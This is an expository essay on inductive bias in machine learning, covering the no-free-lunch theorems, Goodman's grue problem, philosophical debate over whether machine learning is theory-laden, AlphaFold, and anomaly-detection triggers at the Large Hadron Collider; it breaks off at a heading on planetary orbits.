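Even a training set with no errors and a complete history doesn't determine what a model should answer for cases outside it. A learning algorithm needs some basis for choosing between generalisations that fit the examples equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Researchers now call this basis an inductive bias, a term that does not imply prejudice. Any algorithm that generalises has an inductive bias, whether or not its designers chose it.

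### Why the examples leave the next case open

Suppose that a committee has a chair and two other members, and that a program must learn from past votes when a proposal passes. Each person votes yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 voting patterns. A rule fixes the outcome for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The program has seen six of the patterns. In all six, at least one member voted with the chair, and the chair's side won. The program has never seen the chair outvoted two to one. Four rules fit everything it has seen:

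| Rule | Only the chair votes yes | Only the chair votes no |
|---|---|---|
| The chair decides | passes | fails |
| The majority decides | fails | passes |
| The chair and at least one other member must vote yes | fails | fails |
| Either the chair alone or both other members can pass a proposal | passes | passes |

Whatever the program predicts for the two missing patterns, one of the four rules matches both predictions, two match one, and one matches neither. The average is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 correct prediction out of 2, so a program that always predicts a win for the majority does no better on average than one that tosses a coin. The same calculation works whichever six patterns the program sees and whatever their outcomes, so the average over all 256 rules is also 1 out of 2.

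More data doesn't solve the problem unless the data cover nearly every case. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, and after a program has seen m of them, 2^(2ⁿ − m) rules still fit. With ten inputs, a program that has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 cases is left with 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million.

David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Averaged over all possible relations between inputs and outputs, with each weighted equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside the training set. This is the best known of the "no-free-lunch" theorems.

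The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

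Goodman argued that grue seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only to people who start with words like "green" and "blue". A "bleen" thing is the reverse of a grue one, blue if someone examines it before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green", and would think green the artificial property. Goodman's solution was to generalise with words that have a long record of use in earlier generalisations. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how to describe a program's inputs. A program that receives an emerald's colour but not the date of its first examination cannot represent grue.

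### What can justify a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that Wolpert's theorem does not show that all learning algorithms are equally good, partly because the uniform average is itself an assumption. Giving all 256 rules the same weight amounts to treating each outcome as a separate coin toss, so the first six outcomes provide no information about the other two. If outcomes were like this, neither people nor computers could learn anything from experience.

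Someone who knows about committees would weight the rules differently. Say she gives majority voting a probability of 0.7, a deciding chair 0.2, and the other two rules 0.05 each. If she predicts that the majority wins, each of her two predictions has a 0.75 probability of being right, so she can expect 1.5 correct answers out of 2. She does better than chance only if her beliefs about committees are roughly accurate.

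In another version of the theorem, which involves no average, every algorithm does badly in some situation. In the committee example, whatever the program predicts, one of the four rules makes both predictions wrong. An algorithm may still work well in the situations where people use it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as a procedure that takes in nothing but data. Many standard algorithms take in a hypothesis space as well, the set of answers that the program is able to consider, and people choose this space for each application. One can then ask whether the algorithm does about as well as the chosen space allows. The basic method, empirical risk minimisation, selects the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose that there are H hypotheses and m examples, and that the examples and all future cases come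 independently from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the selected hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in the space by no more than:

√(2 ln(2H/δ) / m)

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. If the space contains every possible rule on 20 yes-or-no inputs, H is 2 to the power of 1,048,576 and the formula gives about 12, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. A smaller hypothesis space therefore gives a better guarantee but excludes more rules.

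The guarantee is only relative to the space. As Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2023) puts it, no choice of space has an absolute justification. If a program can only copy one member's vote but the committee goes by majority, the program will be wrong in two of the eight patterns however much data it receives. When all patterns are equally common, its error rate never falls below 25 per cent. That error rate could mean that the space is too narrow, but it could also come from careless minute-taking. An engineer would have to look at which votes the program gets wrong to tell the difference.

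The formula also depends on future cases resembling past ones, which theorists assume partly because it simplifies the mathematics. And the formula doesn't fully explain why modern neural networks often generalise well despite their enormous hypothesis spaces. Their inductive bias seems to come from the training procedure as well as the network's design.

A general preference for simple hypotheses may be enough. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a preference suits the world we live in. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer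 than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Wolpert therefore averages over worlds that consist almost entirely of noise. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favour simple patterns, and that GPT-type language models do so even before training.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity will work on data like those people already have. It does not solve Goodman's problem, since anyone who expects future data to be compressible because past data were is already generalising. Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a large dataset but can change which of two short hypotheses, such as green and grue, is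 simpler. And the simplest rule may be wrong in a particular case. "The chair decides" is the simplest of the four committee rules, since it requires reading only one vote, but majority voting is much more common.

Engineers therefore often add more specific assumptions. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American mail. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Each image had 16 by 16 pixels, so a layer of 256 units, each with its own connection to every pixel, would need 65,536 weights. LeCun's team assumed that one can recognise a shape by combining small local features, and that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is useful elsewhere too. Under these assumptions, each unit needs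 connections to only a small patch, say five by five pixels, and units connected to different patches can share the same 25 weights. Such a layer has to respond to a stroke in the same way wherever it appears. Engineers call this design a convolutional network and have since used it for many other kinds of images.

### The claim that machine learning needs no theory

Data alone give no reason to prefer one prediction about an unseen case over another. The slogan "the end of theory", from the title of a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, is therefore wrong if taken literally to mean that enough data make theory unnecessary. The no-free-lunch theorems still allow a weaker claim, that the assumptions an algorithm needs might be so general that they include nothing about the subject under study.

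Pietsch (2015), in *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science*, argued that two common methods, classification trees and nonparametric regression, are theory-laden externally but not internally. A classification tree sorts cases by a series of questions, which the algorithm picks one at a time according to how well each separates the labels. Nonparametric regression predicts a quantity from cases with similar inputs, without assuming that the relation follows a straight line or any other fixed formula. Pietsch's reasoning was that researchers using either method must frame a question and decide which variables might be relevant, but don't have to suppose in advance how the variables cause or depend on one another. For example, a tree that predicts malaria can use altitude only if someone recorded it, but the researchers need not know anything about mosquitoes.

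This distinction is useful as long as "internal" refers to causes. Nonparametric regression still assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

Other philosophers accept that machine learning works without theory and see this as a weakness. Florian Boge argued in 2022 that a computer simulation begins with a concept of the thing it simulates, whereas deep learning begins only with a concept of the data. A deep learning model may therefore predict well without providing any understanding of the mechanism. Researchers have since tested this worry on models that predict orbits. Boon (2020), in *How Scientists Are Brought Back into Science*, criticized Anderson's essay. Boon agreed that nobody has to supply the learning process with a law or a mechanism, but concluded that this is exactly why machine learning can't replace science. Norelli,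 Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, are more hopeful and argue that data can yield theoretically grounded models.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the premise, shared by Anderson, Boge and Boon, that machine learning can be free of theory. Andrews argues that machine learning is a form of induction, and that induction always needs background assumptions. Andrews attributes the premise to a "theory-free ideal", the view that scientists should minimize or eliminate their theoretical input. It is sensible for researchers not to let a theory decide the result in advance, but Andrews thinks that scientists who pursue the ideal itself merely stop noticing their assumptions, and then mistake them for discoveries. Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin had already complained about the same hope in 1985, criticizing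 researchers who expected the data to "speak to them" through correlation analysis.

Andrews's general argument proves that a learning algorithm needs assumptions, but not that they must be about the subject under study. The committee program needs an inductive bias, for example, but this could be "prefer the shorter rule", which is not a theory of committees.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, build their position on this gap. They ask only about domain theory, by which they mean the laws and models of the science that uses the model, together with its vocabulary and background assumptions. Statistics and engineering do not count. They conclude that model-building is mostly indifferent to domain theory, because people can carry out its steps without referring to any. They set out the argument at length in a draft of August 2025, where they contrast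 neural networks with the standard model of an epidemic:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here S, I and R are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected, and recovered or dead, β is the rate of infection, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Epidemiologists chose these variables and equations because of what they knew about infection, and they use data only to estimate β and γ. An engineer who builds a neural network chooses a general design to suit the format of the data, then uses gradient descent to set the weights. This procedure repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the resulting weights need not individually represent anything a scientist would recognise.

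The contrast is clearest when people move a model to a new field. To apply the epidemic equations to financial risk, economists had to assume that trouble spreads between firms much as disease spreads between people. According to Termine and colleagues, an engineer with a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without knowing anything about knees. Choosing features also used to require expertise. Psychiatric researchers used neuroscience to choose features such as the thickness of the cortex, whereas a convolutional network computes its own features from the pixels.

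Termine and colleagues think the finished model contains some theory. The people who compile a scientific database use the categories of their science, and the model inherits these categories from the data. They call this "theory-infection" and describe it as asymptomatic because the theory plays no part in setting the weights.

The hospital software that used cost as a label for medical need is a good test of this view. Its developers could fit the model without any medicine, as Termine and colleagues would expect. But they had to assume that cost reflects medical need, and that assumption affected which patients received extra help. Termine and colleagues can set such cases aside only because they treat preparing data as a separate activity from building models, partly on the grounds that different people usually do it. They also judge success by accuracy on new cases from the same source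 as the training data, so a model that predicts costs accurately counts as a success whatever its effect on patients.

### AlphaFold 2 and a map of cells

Andrews supports the general argument with two cases, and the successful one is AlphaFold 2, a system that the company DeepMind published in 2021. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a competition in which the organisers compared predictions with structures from laboratory experiments, it came close to the accuracy of the experiments. Some of its parts depend on biology and chemistry, and others do not:

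| Part of AlphaFold 2 | What it does | What its designers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned sequences (input) | Compare the protein with its evolutionary relatives | Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution |
| Templates (input) | Supply known structures of similar proteins | Related proteins fold in similar ways |
| Pair representation | Holds information about each pair of amino acids | The shape depends on which amino acids are near each other, and at what angles |
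| Structure module | Produces the positions of the atoms | Moving or turning a whole protein does not change its shape |
| Loss | Penalises wrongly oriented amino acids and, late in training, impossible chemical bonds | Bonds between amino acids have a known geometry |
| Attention and gradient descent | Combine information from different parts of the input, and adjust the weights | Nothing about proteins |

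The inputs draw on the most biological knowledge. If two positions in the chain change together across many species, they are probably in contact, because a mutation in one often requires a matching change in the other. This idea is the reason for supplying the sequences of related proteins. The training examples were structures that biologists had worked out over decades.

Andrews concludes that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because of the concepts its designers built in. Termine and colleagues accept that it contains a lot of theory, but reply that accurate models do not need that theory. Their account of how the theory enters is doubtful. They write that the network follows three steps, from the sequence to local folds, then to the shape of the whole chain, and finally to assemblies of several chains. In Andrews's more detailed description, the network refines the alignment and the pair information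 together, without those three steps.

Removing some of the theory can test whether it was necessary, which one success with it can't show. Google DeepMind partly did this in the next version, AlphaFold 3 (2024), which has no built-in rule that turning a molecule leaves its shape unchanged and no penalty for impossible bonds. It still predicts structures very accurately, but it also still uses aligned sequences and experimental structures. This favours Termine and colleagues' view of the network's design and Andrews's view of the data.

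The designers could not have worked out the shape of any particular protein from this biology alone. They assumed that touching positions change together, but not which positions touch, and a laboratory can check the predicted shape. AlphaFold 2 could therefore produce results that its designers did not already know, even though they had assumed a great deal.

Andrews's contrasting case comes from research on gene activity in single cells. Biologists measure thousands of genes in up to millions of cells to see which cells form groups. In a popular procedure, they reduce the measurements to a few dozen combinations that preserve most of the variation. They then use a program called t-SNE or UMAP to place the cells on a flat map, with similar cells close together. Supporters recommend the procedure as driven by the data and free from human preconceptions.

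Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 on data whose true structure they knew. They could not recognise the original shape in the resulting map, which also showed groups that did not exist. Some distortion is unavoidable because at most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from one another. If four types of cell all differ equally and the map puts them at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides, so two of the six pairs look less closely related than the rest.

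Andrews blames the theory-free ideal, and biologists plausibly trusted the maps too readily because they believed that no one's assumptions had shaped them. But Chari and Pachter needed only geometry to expose the distortion. The programs had an inductive bias toward keeping near neighbours together at the expense of other distances, and that bias was a poor fit for the conclusions people drew. To do better, Chari and Pachter recommend deciding beforehand which features of the cells matter and choosing a measure of similarity to match, which takes knowledge of biology to do well. The case does not refute Termine and colleagues, whose claim concerns models that make predictions one can score. Here there were no labels, so biologists could not have noticed the problem from an error rate.

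### How much depends on the word "theory"

The dispute is partly verbal. Nobody disagrees about what a convolutional network does, for example, but descriptions of its design differ. Sterkenburg treats the assumption that a feature detector is useful anywhere in an image as local knowledge of the task, and cites LeCun's team, who described it in much the same way. Termine and colleagues treat the choice of a convolutional network as engineering, because the same design works for cats, dogs and skin cancers. Andrews uses "theory" for any prior conception of the subject, so the assumption would count as theory.

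Even their readings of Boon differ for this reason. Andrews lists Boon among the philosophers who think machine learning is free of theory, because Boon wrote that the learning process needs no laws or mechanisms. Termine and colleagues list Boon among those who think theory is unavoidable, because Boon also wrote that scientists need their knowledge at every small step of the research. Both readings are fair, since Boon was writing about the algorithm in the first passage and the people around it in the second. The physicist Beauchemin (2026) uses "theory-laden" differently, in a talk on an AI method for correcting the distortions that a particle detector introduces. Beauchemin describes theory-ladenness as desirable because the method works better with an inductive bias. On that usage every learning algorithm is theory-laden, so the question that divides Andrews from Termine and colleagues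 can't arise.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can test, such as whether a model built without domain theory will stay accurate when conditions change. Termine and colleagues mention researchers who expect causal knowledge to help with this and others who trust general-purpose methods. They think philosophers should now ask whether engineers ought to use domain theory, instead of insisting that engineers can't avoid it. That seems right for network design. For labels, the hospital case suggests that engineers will rely on some claim about the subject whether they mean to or not, so they should know which claim it is.

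### Whether the assumptions must include values

If the data do not determine which hypothesis an algorithm should select, something else must, and some philosophers argue that this includes social and moral values. Gabbrielle Johnson made this case in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). Scientists choose between theories partly by general standards such as simplicity, and Johnson argued that nobody can cleanly separate these standards from social values. In one of Johnson's examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high as a result. Treating the male body as the standard made the research simpler but also reflected a social bias. Ravit Dotan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorems. Without assumptions, accuracy can't distinguish between hypotheses,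 and Dotan argued that any further standard would have to be justified by something other than accuracy.

Sterkenburg thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly, because beliefs about facts can fill the gap. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. If she believes, with the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, she can infer that other samples will have it too. Haüy's principle may be false, but she relies on it because she thinks it is true. LeCun's team relied on a belief about images in the same way. If a sceptic demands a justification that assumes nothing, social values can't provide one either.

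Sterkenburg still accepts that people who build a real algorithm make choices for reasons other than truth. LeCun's team wanted few mistakes, but gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count of mistakes does not. So they minimised the average squared error, a reasonable choice but not one the evidence required. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience belongs in the same category as the social values that concern Johnson.

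Moral values enter more obviously through the costs of different mistakes. Johnson compares a program that turns on an office light when it recognises a person with one that helps a car avoid collisions. Suppose that the program estimates a probability p that a person is present, that a false alarm costs 1, and that missing a person costs c. The expected cost of reporting a person is 1 − p and the expected cost of not reporting one is pc, so the program should report a person whenever:

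p > 1/(1 + c)

For the office light, c might be 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For the car, c might be 99, which gives 0.01. Both products could use the same estimate of p, so in this simple case the belief about the world is separate from the judgement about harm. The two are harder to separate when engineers weight the loss by the harm each mistake does. A model that can't fit every case will then become more accurate where mistakes do more harm and less accurate elsewhere, so its estimates will depend partly on what its designers wanted to avoid.

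## Searching for events that no theory predicts

Particle physicists have tried harder than most scientists to observe without presupposing the answer. Their main theory, the Standard Model, describes the known elementary particles and every force between them except gravity. Theorists have proposed many extensions of it, but the Large Hadron Collider has revealed no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. The next one may be a particle that no theorist has described. Physicists who look only for predicted particles could miss it, and they might be unable to go back and search for it, because the collider's detectors discard almost everything they register.

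### How a detector chooses what to keep

The collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons around a ring in opposite directions. Inside each of its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, bunches can cross 40 million times a second. About 60 pairs of protons collide at each crossing, and physicists call the record of one crossing an event. A full ATLAS event takes up 1.5 megabytes (Toffolin, 2026, *The ATLAS Trigger System*), so keeping every event would require storing 60 terabytes a second. A system called the trigger therefore selects a few events and deletes the rest.

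In the first stage, custom electronics examine coarse data from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the detectors for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The electronics keep about 100,000 events a second, or one in 400. The first stage at CMS keeps the same fraction and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). In the second stage, ATLAS uses some 60,000 processor cores to reconstruct the remaining events in full detail, typically in 0.3 seconds. About 3,000 events a second, or one in 13,000 of the original crossings, go into the main store. ATLAS also saves up to 6,000 events a second in a reduced form of 4.5 kilobytes, for physicists who prefer more events to more detail.

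The selection criteria come largely from existing theory. *A case study in experimental exploration* (Karaca, 2016) reproduces a list from the 2003 ATLAS design report. Its energies are those directed across the beam, in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and a jet is a spray of particles from a quark or gluon.

| An event passes if it contains | What physicists hoped to catch |
|---|---|
| An isolated electron of at least 25 GeV | W, Z and Higgs bosons, top quarks, and heavier relatives of the W and Z that some theories predict |
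| Two isolated photons of at least 20 GeV each | Higgs bosons that decay into two photons |
| A jet of at least 400 GeV | Known strong interactions, new heavy particles, and the partner particles that the theory of supersymmetry predicts |
| At least 200 GeV of missing energy, which suggests that something escaped unseen | New phenomena |

The thresholds are high because heavy particles tend to decay into energetic ones, while most of the well-understood processes that would otherwise fill the storage produce little energy perpendicular to the beam. A new process that produced only low-energy particles would mostly go unrecorded. ATLAS physicists guard against this by adding criteria with thresholds below 10 GeV and keeping a fixed fraction of the events that pass, which they call prescaling. Prescaling helps only with fairly common processes. If they keep one such event in 1,000, and an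 unknown process produces 5,000 a year, they can expect to record five.

### Whether a selection based on theory can explore

In 1997 the historians and philosophers of science Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each described what they called exploratory experimentation. Steinle's model case was André-Marie Ampère's work with a magnetic needle near a current-carrying wire. Ampère had no developed theory of electromagnetism to test. He varied the strength of the battery, the length and material of the needle, and its position around the wire to find out which of these mattered. Later writers mostly agreed that experimenters explore in this sense only when they lack a well-formed theory of what they are studying. That condition would rule out nearly all the work at the Large Hadron Collider.

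Karaca disagrees. He calls a procedure exploratory if it extends the range of possible outcomes of an experiment, whether or not it relies on theory. The ATLAS criteria rely on the theories that the experiment is supposed to test. But physicists chose varied criteria so that the stored events could support or contradict many theories at once, and they added the prescaled criteria for processes that nobody had modelled. An isolated electron of 25 GeV may come from a Higgs boson, a particle in a rival theory or something else, and the trigger keeps the event in each case.

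Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, object that this definition is too broad. Running the collider for another month or slowing the wear on a detector part also extends the range of possible outcomes. They argue that what makes an inquiry exploratory is its aims, especially which mistake the physicists most want to avoid. Their example is what they call a signature-based, model-independent search. In a targeted search, physicists simulate a hypothetical particle and choose the event selection that would best reveal it. In a model-independent search, they choose a type of event because the trigger collects it efficiently and the detector measures it precisely, then look for any significant excess over what the Standard Model predicts. They accept a looser standard of criticism than in a targeted search because they are more worried about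 missing a discovery than about announcing a false one.

These searches still use theories of undiscovered particles. When a search finds nothing, physicists usually report which versions of particular theories the result excludes, and to calculate this they need to know how often the detector would have recorded the particles those theories predict. They also choose searches partly to fill the gaps that targeted ones leave. And they use theory to decide which types of event to examine, because each additional place they look increases the chance of a fluke. Physicists express the size of an excess in standard deviations, or sigma, and ordinary fluctuations produce an excess of 3 sigma or more about once in 740 tries. If the data contained nothing new, someone who looked in 100 independent places would have a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one such excess, and someone who looked in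 1,000 would have a 74 per cent chance.

Beauchemin and Staley's account explains why physicists can use almost the same procedure to look for predicted particles and unknown ones. They looked for the Higgs boson, with a particular theory in mind, as a bump in the combined mass of two photons, and they look for unknown particles as a bump in the combined mass of two jets. Karaca's emphasis on possible outcomes is more useful, though, for understanding what an experiment can find. A trigger with a threshold of 25 GeV will delete an event whose only electron has 10 GeV, even if the physicist hopes for a surprise.

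### How a program learns to flag the unusual

Physicists increasingly use anomaly detection, in which a program learns from data what ordinary events look like and flags those that differ. One common design is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the measurements of an event into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the measurements from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The few numbers cannot hold all the information in the measurements, so the autoencoder becomes good at reconstructing common events at the expense of rare ones. Physicists then use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score.

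Suppose each event consists of two measurements, and in ordinary events the second is twice the first. An autoencoder that can store only one number will learn to store a position along that line. It reconstructs the event (3, 6) perfectly, so the score is 0. It reconstructs the event (3, 1) as the nearest point on the line, (1, 2), so the score is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. But it would also give a score of 0 to (300, 600), even if no measurement in training had exceeded 10. It detects departures from the relation between the measurements, but not unusually large measurements that fit the relation.

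A different method needs two samples of real events, one of which may contain more of the unknown signal. Physicists train a classifier to tell the samples apart, without knowing which events, if any, are signal. Let s and b be the probabilities of a given set of measurements for signal and for ordinary background events. If a fraction f of the first sample is signal and the second sample is pure background, those measurements are more common in the first sample by a factor of:

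(f·s + (1 − f)·b) / b = f·(s/b) + 1 − f

This factor rises with s/b, so the events most typical of the first sample are also the most signal-like. For example, if f is 0.1 and a feature appears in half of signal events but only 1 per cent of background events, it is 5.9 times as common in the first sample as in the second. If there is no signal, f is 0 and the factor is 1 everywhere, so the classifier learns only noise.

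Physicists often obtain two such samples by taking one from events whose two jets have a combined mass within a narrow window and the other from events on either side of it. This assumes that the new particle would produce a narrow peak in mass and that background events inside the window resemble those outside. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that most proposals leave such assumptions unstated. Users of autoencoders assume that new physics lies where ordinary events are rare. An autoencoder may miss a signal that lies where ordinary events are common, however many signal events there are. A mixed-sample classifier can find a signal there, but only if it has enough signal events to learn from. As the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest, neither method is better for every possible anomaly.

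### Anomaly detection inside the trigger

Sugizaki (2025) suggested in *GELATO*, a talk about the first anomaly-detection trigger at ATLAS, that new physics may have escaped notice because the usual triggers discard it. Applying anomaly detection to stored events cannot find what the trigger has already discarded, so both experiments have built it into the trigger itself.

CMS runs two such programs in its first stage. AXOL1TL scores the list of particles, jets and energy totals that the trigger has put together. CICADA scores the pattern of energy in the calorimeter before other algorithms group it into objects. According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026), this makes it good at spotting events with many low-energy particles, which may never form a recognisable object. Physicists trained both programs on "zero bias"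 data, events that the detector recorded at random. Each program scores an event in under 100 nanoseconds.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two programs selected more than four billion events during 2024. Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost, because no other first-stage algorithm selected them. As a check, the physicists plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in the events AXOL1TL had selected. Peaks appeared for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody had given the program a description of either. The rarer Z boson stood out more strongly than in the random sample.

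The 740 million events are less than a fifth of the total, so the conventional algorithms would have kept the great majority anyway. The collaboration attributes the overlap to the fact that both programs favour events with many objects and a lot of energy, as the usual criteria do. It concludes that the choices of training data, inputs and design "each introduce some bias despite the model-agnostic design goal". A change in the accelerator or the detector can also shift the scores, so physicists have to monitor the programs and retrain them from time to time.

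CMS has already changed its definition of an anomaly once. Earlier versions of AXOL1TL used an output of the encoder alone as the score, but the fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the new version catches more of most benchmark signals at the same total rate. Those benchmarks are simulations of particles that theorists have already proposed. Theory plays no part in training the program, but it helps physicists decide which version is better, and they can't measure how well either would catch something nobody has thought of.

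The ATLAS program, GELATO, scores events at both stages of the trigger. According to slides by Addepalli (2026), physicists first watched the selection rate without saving any events, then enabled the program step by step. Giacalone reports that GELATO was passing one event a second at the first stage and one every ten seconds at the second. The targets were 500 and 10 a second, respectively.

### What the searches have found

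None of these methods has yet found a new particle. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) summarises the most thorough test so far, a CMS search through collisions from 2016 to 2018. The physicists looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each producing a jet with an unusual internal structure. They applied five methods, including an autoencoder and three kinds of mixed-sample classifier. With each method, they kept the 1 per cent of events with the highest anomaly scores and looked for a bump in the combined mass of the two jets.

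The largest excess was 2.9 sigma, at a mass of 2.3 teraelectronvolts (2,300 GeV). The method that produced it was a variant of one that gave 2.2 sigma at the same mass, so the two results are hardly independent. Two of the other methods found nothing above 1.5 sigma at any mass. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. With five methods and a wide range of masses, a single excess of nearly 3 sigma is unremarkable.

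To find out what the search could have detected, the physicists added artificial signals to simulated data and repeated the whole analysis. They tried one signal whose jets had two prongs, or separate streams of particles, and another whose jets had three. All five anomaly methods were more sensitive to both signals than a search that ignored the structure of the jets. A search designed for the specific signal did better still. A conventional filter for two-pronged jets helped with the two-pronged signal but was much worse than no filter for the three-pronged one. The anomaly methods were less sensitive to an expected signal than a search designed for it, but they offered protection against looking for the wrong signal.

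The physicists also tested whether a mixed-sample classifier could rediscover the top quark in real data without labels. It isolated a clear excess of more than 10 sigma. They then scrambled one input at a time to see which affected the score most. From those inputs they worked out that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, which correctly describes a top quark's decay. The test was fairly easy, however, because two of the three most important inputs were measures that physicists had designed to recognise bottom quarks and to count prongs. A new particle might differ from the background in a property that nobody has designed a measure for.

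The CMS Collaboration says it will need further statistical analysis before it can draw conclusions about new physics from the 740 million events that only the anomaly triggers saved.

### Why rarity depends on the choice of variables

Even a perfect model of ordinary events would not settle which of them are unusual, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a continuous quantity, programs measure rarity by probability density, the probability per unit of the quantity. Describing the same events with a different quantity stretches the units in some places and shrinks them in others, which changes the density.

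Suppose that a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 throughout, so no value is unusual. Now suppose that another physicist records y = x² for the same events. Then x = √y, and the density of y is:

p(y) = 1 × |d√y/dy| = 1/(2√y)

An event with x = 0.1 has y = 0.01 and a density of 5. An event with x = 0.9 has y = 0.81 and a density of about 0.56, so it now looks nine times as rare as the first. A third physicist who records z = √x gets a density of 2z, which is about 0.63 for the first event and 1.90 for the second, so the order is reversed. If each physicist flags the 1 per cent of events with the lowest density, the one using y will pick events with x above 0.99, and the one using z will pick events with x below 0.01. Their selections do not overlap, even though they have the same events and the same information about them.

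Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, events can be given any ranking by density through a reversible change of variables. They conclude that anyone who uses density to look for anomalies is assuming that certain variables are the right ones, and should state that assumption.

Physicists routinely make choices like this. Kasieczka and colleagues used simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics, a community challenge in anomaly detection held in 2020. They described each event in two ways, by the masses of its two main jets, m₁ and m₂, and by the logarithms of those masses, which are often used for quantities that cover a wide range. Taking logarithms multiplies the density by m₁ × m₂, which makes heavy jets look less unusual. If an event with two jets of 500 GeV is ten times as rare as one with two jets of 100 GeV under the first description, it is 2.5 times as common under the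 second. The researchers selected the most anomalous 1 per cent of background events under each description and found that the two selections agreed on only about 20 per cent of events.

The CMS team had a related problem in its search for unusual jets. An autoencoder tends to flag events of very high mass because they are rare, and this would distort the mass spectrum in which the physicists were looking for a bump. They therefore set a separate threshold for each mass, so that an event was flagged only if it was unusual compared with others of similar mass. This sensible correction rested on their judgement that high mass alone should not count as an anomaly.

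Mixed-sample classifiers largely avoid the difficulty. They estimate the ratio of two densities, and a reversible change of variables multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. In Kasieczka and colleagues' tests, the classifiers' performance did not depend on which variables described the data. But a ratio requires a second distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh note that choosing one amounts to a guess about where the anomalies are. In the search for a bump, the guess is that the anomalies share a mass. The cancellation also does not recover information missing from the inputs, such as the scattered low-energy deposits that reach CICADA but not AXOL1TL.

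Physicists can still accomplish a good deal by combining methods that rest on different assumptions. The CMS search set the first limits on several kinds of many-pronged jets in a mass range that no dedicated search had covered, and the anomaly triggers have saved events with too little energy to pass any conventional threshold. Both increase the range of unexpected events that the experiment could detect, though these events must still show up in variables that someone chose to measure. Physicists who question whether to use mass or its logarithm can try both on stored events, but not on events that the trigger has deleted.

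## Experiments on whether a model reaches ideas absent from its data

An anomaly detector can flag a strange collision, but people still have to explain it. Researchers have also tested whether a learning system can come up with explanations itself. They withhold an idea that people already have and see whether the system arrives at it anyway. Some of these experiments use planetary motion, which Newton explained in 1687. Others use historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. The meaning of a success or failure depends on how much of the idea the researchers actually withheld.

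### Planetary orbits

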